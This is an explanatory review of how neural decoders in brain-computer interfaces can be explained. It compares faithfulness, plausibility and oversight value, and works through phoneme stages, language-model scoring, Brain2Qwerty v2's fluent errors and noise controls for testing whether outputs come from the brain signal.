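# Human-readable explanations for neural decoders: faithfulness and use in oversight

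## Neural decoders, their explanations and what faithfulness means

A neural decoder is a learned model that maps recorded brain activity to text, speech, an image, a command or a clinical label. Researchers train it on recordings paired with the correct outputs, such as electrode recordings made while a volunteer read known sentences aloud. The trained model then computes an output for each new recording. Decoders are the central part of a brain–computer interface (BCI), which lets a person control a device with brain activity. Some implants that treat neurological disease also use decoders.

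Many decoders are neural networks with millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from those parameters why a recording led to a particular word or label. An explanation is a human-readable account of why it did. People who depend on a decoder have reasons to want one. Someone who cannot speak may struggle to point out that the decoder has produced the wrong words, and a clinician may have to decide whether to act on a label that no blood test or scan can confirm.

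### What goes in and what comes out

Recording methods differ in how close they come to single nerve cells and in whether they require surgery.

- Microelectrode arrays penetrate the cortex and pick up spikes, the brief electrical pulses of individual neurons. He, Siok and Wang (2026), in *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, note that these arrays give fine detail over a small area and that decoders built on them often need recalibration.
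- Intracranial EEG records the summed activity of many neurons from inside the skull, either with electrodes on the surface of the brain (electrocorticography, or ECoG) or with thin depth probes. ECoG decoders typically use activity between about 60 and 200 Hz. According to *Stable speech BCI performance during slow progression of ALS*, this activity follows the combined firing rate of the neurons near the electrode, so the loss of one neuron should matter less.
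- Scalp EEG needs no surgery, but the skull weakens and blurs the electrical signal before it reaches the sensors.
- Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields of active neurons with a helmet-like scanner. Bone distorts these fields very little.
- Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind neural activity by seconds. It locates activity well and times it poorly.

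The choice of recording limits what any decoder can extract from the brain, but as He and colleagues point out, a language model may add information to the decoder's output that was never in the recording.

The best-documented communication example is a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how he used a speech BCI for nearly two years, mostly at home without researchers. Surgeons placed four 64-electrode arrays in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. When he tries to speak, a neural network computes probabilities for English phonemes (speech sounds) every 80 milliseconds, and a language model then finds the most likely words in a vocabulary of more than 125,000. The words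 appear on a screen, and a synthetic voice can read them out.

When he copied sentences from a screen, the best version of the decoder got 99.2% of the words right. In everyday use, only he knew what he had wanted to say, so he rated the sentences himself. Of 183,060 sentences, 53.3% were fully correct straight away, he corrected another 12.9% through the interface, and he marked 26.1% as mostly correct. The published figure of 92% "at least mostly correct" combines all three groups, so it includes the sentences he corrected. The copying score and the home ratings are hard to compare because a single wrong word keeps a whole sentence from being fully correct, he often ran several sentences together, and most of the home use came before the best decoder was ready.

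Clinical decoders often output a label. People with Parkinson's disease who take the drug levodopa alternate between an ON state, in which the drug works, and an OFF state, in which symptoms return. Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2026), in *Explainability in AI-enabled medical neurotechnology*, describe two studies that classified these states in the context of deep brain stimulation, in which an implanted electrode sends pulses into the brain. Castaño-Candamil and colleagues (2019) applied a linear classifier to data from four patients who performed a hand task. Sand, Rappel and colleagues (2021) used local field potentials, the summed electrical activity around an electrode. A closed-loop stimulator adjusts its pulses in response to the neural activity it senses, so a wrong label could change the treatment before anyone has seen the label.

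### Where decoders stand in late 2026

Implanted speech decoders now work in homes as well as laboratories, though for very few people. On 17 June 2026, Paradromics (2026), a company in Austin, Texas, announced the first implantation of its wireless Connexus device in the Connect-One trial. The device has 421 microelectrodes and a transceiver in the chest, according to the hospital's statement, *University of Michigan implants first-in-human Paradromics wireless brain-computer interface*, by Fromson. The trial focuses on long-term safety, and the team will follow the participant for six years.

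A woman in her sixties has a motor neuron disease that makes her speech hard for strangers to understand. On 14 September Paradromics (2026) announced that she had moved from copying set sentences to choosing her own words, answering open questions and talking to her grandchildren by telephone. The company describes two of her sentences as free of errors but gives no error rate for the rest. By 26 October, according to Paradromics, she was sending text messages and making calls independently. News India Times reports that the findings are preliminary, that no peer-reviewed journal has published them, and that the three hospitals in the trial plan to recruit up to ten people.

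Other groups are reducing the equipment or avoiding surgery. *FETTUCCINE* (Pandarinath, 2026) reports a brain-to-text system that runs its models on an ordinary mobile device and has a word error rate as low as 4.39% on public recordings from one implant user. *Scientists decode typed sentences from brain activity without surgery* (Dolan) describes Brain2Qwerty, an MEG decoder. Healthy volunteers typed sentences from memory, and the decoder got 29% of the characters wrong on average and 18% for the best participant. *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (Johnson) reports that researchers at the University of California, Davis, turned one man's brain signals directly into speech and enabled a trained singer with ALS to sing a scale.

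### The kinds of explanation

Developers can explain a decoder's output in several ways.

- Readable intermediate stages are quantities that the decoder computes between signal and output and that a person can interpret, such as the phoneme probabilities in the ALS participant's system.
- Attribution maps are scores for how much each channel, moment or frequency band contributed to an output.
- Concept bottlenecks are designs in which the model first predicts named concepts, for example waveforms that a neurologist would recognise, and then computes its output from them.
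- Prototypes are stored, labelled recordings with which the model compares a new one.
- Written justifications are texts in which a language model gives reasons for the decoder's output.

Few clinical systems come with any of these. Schopp and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of closed-loop medical neurotechnology, published between 2010 and January 2025, and found explanation methods in 14 of them (9%). They counted methods even if the developers did not call them "explainable AI", so the low figure is not due to labelling. Hardware may be part of the reason, since implants have little memory, computing power or battery life to spare. Thirteen of the 14 studies scored or selected input features, an approach related to attribution maps. Not all of these features came from the brain. One study ranked age and body mass index as predictors of complications after surgery.

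### Faithfulness, plausibility and oversight value

The usual starting point is a distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg drew in 2020. As *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) summarises it, plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces a reader, and faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects the reasoning of the model. For neural decoders the terms need a little tightening:

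- faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the decoder computed to reach its output;
- plausibility is the degree to which an explanation looks right to an expert, whether or not it is faithful;
- oversight value is how much an explanation helps a person tell correct outputs from wrong ones and act on the difference.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness, unlike plausibility, can be assessed without human judgement. The tests use interventions, such as replacing the model's trained weights with random numbers. If the explanation stays the same after this change, it cannot describe what the model learned. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes this point from Adebayo and colleagues (2018).

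Another test removes parts of the input. *Cortical-SSM* (2025) applies it to a decoder that recognises imagined movements from scalp EEG. The test ranks the features of a recording by their attribution scores, deletes the top k per cent, and measures the probability the decoder then assigns to the true class. If the map is faithful, this probability should fall steeply while k is small, and rise steeply when the top features are inserted instead. The area under each curve of probability against k summarises the result.

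A faithfulness score depends on the design of the test. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) breaks each faithfulness criterion into a choice of comparisons, a way of assessing each comparison and a rule for combining the results, and shows that criteria can rank the same explanations differently. In *ICE* (2026), explanations of one Llama language model had a win rate of 86.4% when the test deleted words and 42.6% when it replaced them with other text. They would count as faithful by the first figure but not by the second. Anyone who claims that a decoder's explanation is faithful therefore needs to say which test they used.

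Plausibility is a poor substitute for such a test. *ICE* also measured the overlap between the words an explanation highlighted and those human annotators had marked as reasons. Across roughly 400 examples per model, this overlap had almost no correlation with measured faithfulness (below 0.04 in either direction), although a sample of that size could miss a weak link. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) trained models to give more plausible explanations and found that this did not reliably make the explanations more faithful to the model's actual decision process. These experiments show that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, but because neither used brain recordings, they do not show how often this happens in neural decoders.

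In the Parkinson's case, an explanation could be plausible but unfaithful. A classifier might label a patient OFF because of electrical noise from the patient's trembling arm, while a language model writes that activity between 13 and 30 Hz was high, as neurologists expect when the drug wears off. A neurologist would probably accept this explanation, which would draw attention away from the fault. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that persuasive explanations can also hide language models' reliance on spurious correlations. Turpin and colleagues, cited in *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026), found written reasoning that changed under biasing influences it never mentioned.

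The same caution applies to a common argument in decoder research, that attribution maps agree with well-established physiology. Pandarinath reports such agreement for FETTUCCINE. This is evidence that the maps are plausible, but showing that they are faithful would require an intervention such as the deletion test.

An explanation can also be faithful but useless. A printout of every multiplication in the ALS participant's decoder would describe the computation perfectly, but no clinician could use it. A short explanation can be useless too. "Electrode 112 contributed most" may be true of a Parkinson's classifier, but it helps only a reader who knows what electrode 112 should record in the OFF state, and often nobody knows that. Eight of the studies that Schopp and colleagues reviewed describe this double opacity, in which the algorithm is hard to understand and so are the brain and the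 disorder.

Explanations would be valuable for speech decoders because a decoded sentence can be fluent but wrong. The ALS participant rated "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" only "mostly correct", and a listener cannot tell from the sentence which words are wrong. Marking the doubtful words, even crudely, would help oversight here more than a detailed map of the motor cortex would.

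### What the decoder computed, what the brain was doing, what the person meant

A faithful explanation correctly describes what the decoder computed. Readers often want to know what the brain was doing or what the person meant, and a correct description of the computation may be the wrong answer to both questions.

An EEG decoder might be trained to detect whether a person is imagining moving their left or right hand. Blinks produce large voltages at the front of the scalp, so if the volunteers blinked more often in the left-hand trials, the decoder could reach good accuracy from blinks alone. An attribution map that highlights the frontal electrodes would then be entirely faithful to the decoder, but it would be false as a map of the brain activity behind imagined movement, because the voltage comes from the eyes. A user who blinks often because of dry eyes would also send "left" commands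 without intending to. The map would still be useful for oversight by an EEG specialist, who would know where blinks appear and distrust the decoder at once.

A decoder can also misread a person while using genuine brain activity. He and colleagues report that activity in the sensorimotor cortex when people hear speech overlaps with activity when they produce it, so hearing speech could falsely trigger a decoder trained on speaking. A faithful map would point to the speech area, and a physiologist would find nothing odd in it, even though the person had not meant to speak. Imagined speech raises a similar difficulty. Paradromics reports distinct patterns for attempted and imagined speech in its first participant. Adeen Flinker, a neuroscientist outside the trial whom News India Times quotes, sees the same data as replicating earlier findings that imagined and overt speech overlap.

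Even for the simplest decoder, an accurate description of the computation can give a wrong picture of brain activity. Suppose one electrode records x₁ = s + n, where s is the brain signal of interest and n is noise, and a second electrode records only the noise, x₂ = n. The best decoder computes x₁ − x₂, which equals s. Its weights, +1 and −1, describe the computation completely and faithfully, and they give both electrodes equal importance. But the second electrode records none of the signal, so someone who read the weights as a map of brain activity would wrongly locate the signal at both electrodes.

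Researchers face the same problem when they draw conclusions from a decoder's mistakes. Speech decoders most often confuse phonemes that share movements of the lips or tongue. He and colleagues say this is consistent with the cortex organising speech by movement, but add that the errors do not establish the mechanism.

It is even harder to tell from a recording what the person meant. In a copying task the intended sentence is on the screen, but in free conversation only the speaker knows what they meant, so Card and colleagues asked their participant to rate strictly, down to the difference between "cat" and "cats".

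### Built-in and after-the-fact explanations

Some explanations are part of the decoder's computation, and others come from a separate procedure applied to a finished decoder. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in explainable analysis methods for cognitive and computational neuroscience*, call the first kind *ante-hoc*, such as sparse and rule-based models, and the second *post-hoc*, such as saliency maps and counterfactual analysis. Phoneme probabilities, bottleneck concepts and prototypes are normally ante-hoc, and attribution maps and written justifications post-hoc.

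The difference matters because a built-in explanation affects the output. In the ALS participant's system, the language model uses the phoneme probabilities, so a large enough change in them changes the words. In a concept bottleneck, a clinician can correct a concept and see whether the label changes. A written justification usually has no such effect, so deleting it or replacing it with its opposite would leave the decoder's output unchanged. We don't know whether it describes the computation until someone tests it.

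A causal link does not guarantee faithfulness. A built-in stage may explain only part of the computation. Phoneme probabilities, for example, do not show how the network obtained them from the electrodes, or how strongly the language model then overrode them. A stage may also carry information that its name does not indicate. A score called "epileptic spike" could vary with the noise level of the recording, and later layers could use that variation while the clinician sees only the label. Some designs also add a second path from signal to output that bypasses the readable stage. For after-the-fact explanations, tests can provide grounds for trust. *Cortical-SSM* offers its deletion and insertion curves as evidence that the highlighted features affect the decoder's predictions. This evidence is useful, but a recording with pieces missing is unlike anything in the training data, so a decoder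 may respond to the damage as well as to the loss of information.

Liu and colleagues ask for interventions to separate correlation from mechanism, and for checks that an explanation still holds when the hardware, patient group or preprocessing changes. Built-in explanations need these checks as much as other explanations do.

Developers cannot always choose freely between readable models and after-the-fact explanations. Schopp and colleagues found that some researchers favour models that people can read directly, such as linear classifiers and small decision trees, which also suit the limited power of an implant. Others keep deep networks because these perform better, for instance in work on brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Users of a network designed without a readable stage have only after-the-fact explanations.

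## Phonemes and characters as readable stages of a speech decoder

Most implanted speech decoders work in two stages, like the ALS participant's home system. A neural network computes phoneme probabilities, and a search then finds the sentence that best fits both those probabilities and ordinary English. The phonemes are a built-in explanation because someone who can read a phonetic transcription can see what the network decoded from the brain signal before a language model turned it into words. Typing decoders can use letters in the same way.

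*A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) describes the system whose design became the usual starting point for later speech decoders. Many of them keep its stages, though later decoders are more accurate. The ALS participant's home system developed from one that keeps these stages, the decoder in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*.

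T12, the participant in the 2023 study, has ALS. She can make sounds but cannot speak intelligibly. Surgeons placed two microelectrode arrays in area 6v, part of the premotor cortex, and two in area 44, part of Broca's area. The arrays in area 44 recorded almost no information about speech movements, so the decoder used only the 128 electrodes in area 6v.

### From electrodes to phoneme probabilities

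For each electrode, the decoder first counts how often the voltage crosses a threshold, which roughly tracks the spikes of nearby neurons, and measures the signal power in the frequency band where spikes appear. It collects both measurements in short time bins and smooths them. With 128 electrodes, this gives 256 numbers per bin.

A recurrent neural network then processes the bins in order, carrying forward a summary of earlier bins so that its output also depends on them. Every 80 milliseconds it computes a probability for each phoneme, for a silence symbol that marks the gap between words, and for a blank symbol that means nothing new has started. Signals from the same electrode change from day to day, so the team gave the network a separate input layer for each recording day.

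T12 tried to say sentences that she saw on a screen, so the team knew which phonemes she attempted and in what order, but not when she attempted each one. They therefore trained the decoder with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which rewards the right phonemes in the right order and leaves the timing open. As a result, the moment when a "P" appears in the output is not reliable evidence of when she tried to say it.

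The decoder still has to turn a long row of symbols, one for every 80 milliseconds, into a short phoneme sequence. The rule is to merge repeated symbols and then delete the blanks. If "_" stands for the blank and "IY" for the vowel in "peas", the row

P P _ IY IY IY _ Z Z

collapses to P IY Z, which is "peas". A blank between two identical symbols keeps them apart, so P _ P gives two Ps and P P gives one.

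Many different rows collapse to the same sequence. CTC multiplies the step-by-step probabilities along each row and adds up the results for all rows that give the sequence:

p(sequence | brain activity) = Σ over rows that collapse to the sequence [ p₁(symbol) × p₂(symbol) × … ]

This sum matters to anyone who reads the phonemes as an explanation. Suppose there are two time steps, and at each one the network assigns a probability of 0.6 to the blank and 0.4 to P. The most probable row is two blanks (0.36), which collapses to nothing. But three rows collapse to a single P: "P P" (0.16), "P _" (0.24) and "_ P" (0.24), for a total of 0.64. A screen that showed only the top symbol at each step would be empty, even though a single P is the more probable output.

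Published phoneme strings usually come from this top-symbol reading, known as greedy decoding. *Time-Masked Transformers with Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for Neural Speech Decoding* (2025) also uses it to compute the phoneme error rate. The search for the sentence uses the probabilities themselves, so the printed string leaves out information that the decoder uses. A faithful display would include at least the close alternatives.

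### How the search chooses a sentence

The search builds candidate sentences word by word, looks up how each word sounds, and drops candidates that fall too far behind. It ranks the remaining candidates by a combined score:

score = log p(neural evidence for the sentence) + λ log p(sentence under the language model)

The neural term is high when the phoneme probabilities match the pronunciation of the sentence. The other term, the language prior, is high when the sentence is likely in English, regardless of the neural activity. The weight λ sets how much the prior counts, and developers normally choose it by trying several values on sentences held out of training. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so the decoder picks the sentence with the score closest to zero.

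For example, a speech decoder might have to choose between "please pass the bees" and "please pass the peas". The sentences differ in one phoneme, B or P, and the lips close for both.

| | Neural evidence | Language model | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 0.6 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "bees" | −6 | −14 | −13.0 | −14.4 | −20 |
| B: "peas" | −9 | −9 | −13.5 | −14.4 | −18 |

Sentence A leads by 3 on the neural evidence, and sentence B leads by 5 on the language model. A therefore wins when 3 > 5λ, or λ < 0.6. The sentences tie at λ = 0.6, and B wins above that.

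Splitting the score into its two parts explains this ranking exactly. At λ = 1 the decoder prints "peas" even though the neural evidence favours "bees" by a factor of about 20 (e³). The two part scores reveal this but the printed sentence does not, so a user who meant "bees" would have good reason to want both scores on the screen. The split also partly answers the question of "who said what", which He and colleagues raise about speech decoders with language models.

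The split does not explain how the network obtained the phoneme probabilities, or why "bees" has −6 and "peas" −9. T12 may have tried to say a B, the network may have mistaken a P for a B, or electrical noise may have caused the difference. Looking at the electrodes would not easily show which explanation is right. In T12's recordings, Willett and colleagues found that signals related to the jaw, larynx, lips and tongue were mixed together even on single electrodes, so no electrode can be used to track the lips alone.

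The neural term also reflects more than brain activity. A recurrent network trained on thousands of English sentences can learn which phonemes tend to follow one another, and this knowledge affects its phoneme probabilities. A noise control, which replaces the brain signal with random input, can show how much of the output doesn't depend on that signal.

The search also limits what readers can inspect, because the two-part score covers only the candidates it kept. The correct sentence will have no score if the search dropped it early or if it contains a name missing from the vocabulary.

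The formula varies between real systems. According to *Reading Minds, No Brain Implant Required*, the first version of Brain2Qwerty, which decodes typed sentences from MEG, took a weighted average of two probabilities for each character, one from the network that processes the brain signal and one from a language model given the previous nine characters. This average can also be split into its parts if the developers keep both probabilities.

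### What each stage contributes to accuracy

Because the phonemes are readable, researchers can measure errors before and after the language model. The usual measure for words is the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words and N the number of words in the correct sentence. The phoneme error rate and character error rate apply the same formula to phonemes and characters.

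In the 2023 study, T12 attempted sentences with two vocabularies. With 125,000 words available, the network got 19.7% of the phonemes wrong and the complete decoder got 23.8% of the words wrong. With 50 words, the word error rate dropped to 9.1%, although the phoneme error rate was no better (21.4%). The improvement came from the search having fewer words to choose from, but someone who saw only the word error rates could easily have attributed it to the implant.

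Applying a better language model to the same network outputs after the experiment also lowered the word error rate, from 23.8% to 17.4%, while the phoneme error rate stayed at 19.7%. Willett and colleagues conclude from the phoneme results that good performance does not depend too heavily on a language model. That is reasonable for the network, which got about four in five phonemes right without a language model. It fits the word error rates less well, since these changed a great deal when only the vocabulary or the language model changed.

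Other teams have since superseded these figures. *Brain-to-Text Benchmark '24* (Willett, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports on a public competition that used T12's recordings. The winning entry had a word error rate of 5.8%, compared with 9.7% for the baseline, which followed the 2023 design. By late 2025 the best published rate was 5.1% on the same benchmark and 1.76% on a successor benchmark with recordings from another participant. Both results come from a decoder called BIT, which also exists in a version without a phoneme stage. These are offline results on stored recordings, so they do not show what T12 would have experienced in conversation.

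The two-stage design also needs less memory than it used to. Earlier leading decoders used about 320 GB to hold a precomputed graph of possible word sequences. In *LightBeam*, Feghhi, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead put a large language model inside the search, and they report state-of-the-art results on both benchmarks with about 10 GB.

In the competition, a lower phoneme error rate did not always bring a lower word error rate. One team's networks had a phoneme error rate of about 15% but produced more word errors than the baseline. Another team's network matched the baseline's phoneme error rate, but its word error rate was 1.5 percentage points higher.

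A likely reason is that the phoneme error rate depends only on the top symbol. Suppose the speaker meant P. A network that gives B a probability of 0.5 and P 0.45 makes one phoneme error, and so does a network that gives B 0.95 and P 0.001. But the search can recover "peas" easily from the first set of probabilities and only with difficulty from the second. A screen showing only the top symbol would display B for both networks, which is another argument for displaying alternatives.

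A decoder can also derive phonemes from more detailed units. The winning team had its network predict about 1,600 transitions between phonemes, because the mouth moves into a "D" differently depending on the preceding vowel. Summing over the preceding phoneme then gave the probability of each current phoneme. This reduced the phoneme error rate from 16.62% to 15.34%. The phonemes remain readable, but part of the computation happens in transitions that few users would want to inspect.

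#### When a language model rewrites the sentence

The largest improvements in the competition came from a further step that all three top entries used. The teams ran several networks, collected a candidate sentence from each, and used a large language model to produce the final text. The two-part score explains why each search selected its candidate. Whether it also explains the final sentence depends on what the language model is allowed to do.

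In the second-placed entry, the language model picked the more likely of two sentences, so it was still choosing between scored candidates. The third-placed team found that its language model sometimes added introductory phrases or invented content, and that this was the largest source of word errors. The team told the model to choose the most accurate transcript, but the model could still write a sentence that none of the networks had produced. Such a sentence is not in the original ranking, so splitting the score cannot explain it.

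The winning team gave GPT-3.5 the decoded phonemes along with ten candidate sentences. *Brain-to-Text Decoding with Context-Aware Neural Representations and Large Language Models* (2024) argues that the candidates alone would not show the phoneme sequence they came from or the mistakes the search had introduced. With this step, the word error rate fell from about 8.1% to 5.8%. A reader can still compare the final sentence with the phonemes and notice a mismatch, but can't see why GPT-3.5 preferred one wording over another.

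### Brain2Qwerty v2 and the cost of fluent text

Brain2Qwerty v2 shows the same problem with characters. In *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recorded nine volunteers with MEG for ten hours each while they typed 22,000 sentences in total. The decoder's word error rate averaged 39%. The volunteers were healthy and made real finger movements, so the result does not yet apply to people with paralysis.

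The first version needed to know when each key was pressed. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025) lists this among its limitations, since a person who cannot type has no keystrokes to time. The second version works from a continuous stretch of signal. *Text Without Typing* describes its three parts:

- an encoder, which turns the MEG signal into a sequence of characters and also into embeddings, the lists of numbers from which it computes those characters;
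- an aligner, which groups the character embeddings into words wherever the encoder has predicted a space, and computes one embedding per word;
- a language model (Qwen3-4B), which receives the characters and the word embeddings and writes the corrected sentence.

The characters are the readable stage. The Decoder article *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* gives average error rates with and without language models. The n-gram version uses a simple model of which characters tend to follow one another, as the first Brain2Qwerty did.

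| Version | Word error rate | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw encoder, no language model | 55% | 28% |
| Encoder with n-gram model | 43% | 26% |
| Encoder with large language model (v2) | 39% | 31% |

The large language model gives the best result for words and the worst for characters. This is possible because the two measures count mistakes differently. In an invented example, the encoder outputs "cqrs are not allpwed on this road". Two of the 33 characters are wrong, about 6%, but they make two of the seven words wrong, about 29%. A language model that corrects both typing errors therefore lowers the word error rate by about 29 percentage points and the character error rate by only about 6.

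When the signal is poor, by contrast, the raw encoder may get no complete word right but still have many letters in the right places. A language model trained to write fluent sentences will replace the whole string and lose those correct letters. The character error rate rises, but the word error rate hardly does, because the words were already wrong. Averaged over all sentences, the language model can therefore lower a decoder's word error rate while raising its character error rate.

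The Decoder reports an extreme case from the participant with the weakest results, in which Brain2Qwerty v2 decoded "cars are not allowed on this road" as "had she not fallen down the stairs". Only the word "not" is correct. The output is grammatical and believable, but it describes an accident that the target sentence doesn't mention.

According to The Decoder, the team regards words and meaning as the more relevant measures, because communication depends on meaning. That is sensible on average, and the error rate for meaning improved too. For oversight, though, the kind of error matters as well as the number. A reader can see that a garbled string is unreliable, but gets no such warning from a fluent invention. Showing the encoder's characters next to the final sentence would probably have exposed the mismatch here. Software could also count the differences between the two and flag sentences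 that the language model had changed a great deal.

Such a check would be incomplete because the language model receives word embeddings as well as characters, so information can travel from the brain signal to the sentence without passing through the readable text. A sentence that differs strongly from the characters might be invented, or it might be a correct repair based on the embeddings. To find out how much the language model relies on each input, developers would have to change one while holding the other fixed.

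This family of decoders does use the brain signal. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) found that Brain2Qwerty's character accuracy fell close to chance when synthetic signals replaced the MEG recordings. But a good average doesn't guarantee anything about a single sentence, as the stairs example shows.

The headline figures also warrant some care because accounts of the system differ. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) states that for the best participant, more than half of the sentences contained at most one wrong word. The news site The Decoder puts that share at 47%, with 28% of sentences completely correct. Meta also says the system can decode in real time, while The Decoder reports that real-time use is still missing.

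### Articulatory features

Some decoders use articulatory features as a readable stage closer to the muscles than phonemes or characters. These features describe the position or movement of the lips, jaw, tongue and larynx, such as how high the tongue is in the mouth. In an influential system by Anumanchipalli and colleagues (2019), described by He and colleagues, a first network turned ECoG recordings into movements of the vocal tract, and a second turned those movements into sound.

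Five people who could speak took part. Listeners transcribed the synthetic speech for one of them with the help of a list of possible words. Even with this help, the speech was only partly intelligible. Listeners got a median of 31% of the words wrong with a list of 25 words and 53% with a list of 50.

An articulatory stage would make some errors obvious, because a tongue cannot jump from one place to another. He and colleagues add that such physical constraints can help a decoder learn from less data and transfer from one person to another. However, most users and their families cannot read tongue positions, and a paralysed speaker may make no real movement to compare with the decoded one.

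Phoneme decoders contain articulatory structure even without a separate stage for it. For each phoneme, Willett and colleagues computed the pattern of neural activity that would most raise the network's probability for that phoneme. They compared these patterns with measurements of the mouth movements of a person who speaks normally. For consonants, similarities between the neural patterns had a correlation of 0.61 with similarities between the mouth movements, far above chance. The patterns for the nasal sounds M, N and NG resembled one another, and the patterns for vowels varied with how high and how far forward the tongue was.

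This is evidence about the trained network itself, so it is stronger than a general remark that the decoder uses signals from a speech area. It helps explain why the network confuses B with P more readily than with a vowel. As a rule of thumb, a clinician could treat a swap between two lip sounds as an ordinary mistake and a run of unrelated sounds as a possible sign of a fault in the recording. But the patterns are averages for each phoneme, so they do not show why the network output a B in one particular sentence.

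### Decoders without a phoneme stage

End-to-end decoders turn brain activity into text with a single network that developers can train as a whole. An early example by Makin and colleagues (2020), described by He and colleagues, had a word error rate of about 3% for its best participant. However, it only had to recognise new repetitions of 50 known sentences, which is far easier than decoding free speech.

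Developers have several reasons to remove the separate phoneme stage. *MAS-BIT* (2026) argues that it is a bottleneck, because information that phoneme probabilities can't represent is lost, and phoneme errors carry over into the words. An end-to-end decoder also doesn't need a fixed list of pronunciations or a word graph that uses a lot of memory.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful comparison in *A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding*. They built the BIT decoder in two forms that share the same pretrained encoder. One passes phoneme probabilities to a conventional search, and the other passes the encoder's internal numbers to a language model that can also process audio. An "ensemble" combines several trained copies.

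| Word error rate of BIT | With phoneme stage | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 benchmark, single model | 6.35% | 15.67% |
| 2024 benchmark, ensemble | 5.10% | 10.22% |
| 2025 benchmark, single model | 4.06% | 11.06% |
| 2025 benchmark, ensemble | 1.76% | 7.76% |

The version with the readable phoneme stage was more accurate in every row of the table and faster, taking 0.24 seconds per sentence rather than 0.95. The two versions use different language models, so the phoneme stage may not account for the whole gap. Still, developers who kept the phonemes did not have to accept lower accuracy.

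The gap has since narrowed. *BrainWhisperer* (2026) adapts Whisper, a speech recognition model, to neural recordings and reports an end-to-end word error rate below 10%. It calls this a first for end-to-end decoders, but BIT's ensemble had already reached 7.76%, so the claim can hold only for single models. *MAS-BIT* reports better results than BIT's end-to-end ensemble without combining several independently trained models. It claims the best performance only among end-to-end decoders.

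An end-to-end decoder mainly loses the two-part score. It computes the probability of the next word from the brain signal and the previous words together, so it gives no separate figure for the neural evidence. If it prints "peas", nobody can look up whether the brain signal pointed to "bees".

Developers could try to estimate the missing figure. They could run the language model once with the brain signal and once without it, and take the difference:

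log p(word | brain signal, previous words) − log p(word | previous words)

A large positive difference would suggest that the brain signal supported the word. Like other after-the-fact explanations, however, this one may be unreliable. The language model has learned to work with a brain signal, so its behaviour without one may be a poor guide to its normal language prior.

Developers also can't intervene at a named point in an end-to-end decoder, because its internal numbers have no phoneme labels. With a phoneme stage, they can raise the probability of P, run the search again and see whether the sentence changes.

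Some end-to-end decoders still produce phonemes as a side output. BIT's developers train its encoder to predict phonemes before connecting it to the language model. The phoneme scores guide the training but never reach the language model, so displaying them next to the decoded sentence might give a helpful hint but would not show a stage of the computation. The encoder also continues to change while it learns to produce sentences, so the earlier phoneme read-out may no longer match what the language model receives.

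Zhang and colleagues use attention weights, numbers that determine how strongly a network draws on each part of its input, to show which moments of BIT's neural input line up with which words. But they take these weights from a variant of BIT with a different connecting layer from the one in their main experiments. The alignment may well carry over to the main decoder, but it does not describe that decoder's own computation. *Do Speech BCIs Need Larger Models?* (2026) replaces the phoneme-to-text pipeline with a combination of neural and linguistic features, and reports an orderly progression from neural to linguistic to text representations inside the model. This describes how the model is organised in general, but a user with a doubtful sentence on the screen would need an explanation of that sentence.

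A few designs keep part of the readable structure. *Brain2Speech-Net* (2026) turns brain activity into sound without producing text, but it passes the signal through a bottleneck tied to phonemes during training. The values in this bottleneck also vary with neighbouring sounds, so they contain information that a phoneme label would leave out. *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* (Khanday, Gonzalez-Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoder with no external language model. It converts recordings from a participant with ALS directly into characters and gets 23.8% of them wrong. No separate language model can turn its output into fluent but invented text, though readers have to work out many of the words themselves.

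## Testing whether decoded text and images come from the brain signal

Brain2Qwerty v2 decoded a sentence about cars as one about falling down the stairs, and its language model made the wrong sentence fluent. Many text and image decoders now end in a similar pretrained generator, which learned to write or draw from huge collections of text and pictures unrelated to the brain. These generators produce good sentences or sharp images from almost any input, even a useless one.

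How strongly a fluent output supports the claim that a decoder works depends on a ratio:

P(fluent output | the decoder uses the brain signal) ÷ P(fluent output | the decoder ignores it)

For a decoder that outputs single letters without a language model, the second probability is tiny, because random letters almost never form an English sentence. With a pretrained generator, both probabilities are close to 1, and so is their ratio, so fluency is hardly evidence. The same applies to pictures. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures from brain activity, calls realism weak evidence because modern generators commonly produce realistic images whether or not they are correct.

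Accuracy is better evidence, but a decoder can get part of its score without any brain signal. A generator trained on film reviews will get some words right by writing "movie" and "good" often. Researchers therefore have to measure the decoder's score when the signal is missing or wrong. They should do this before they explain any output by referring to brain activity, because an attribution method can produce a map of "important" electrodes even for a decoder that barely uses them.

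### Noise, mismatched recordings and free generation

Researchers can apply a noise control at two stages. If they replace the brain signal with noise only when they test a trained decoder, they learn whether the decoder uses its input. If they also train a decoder on noise, they learn how high a score it can reach from the training texts alone. A decoder trained on real recordings has to beat the scores from both controls before researchers can attribute any of its performance to the recordings.

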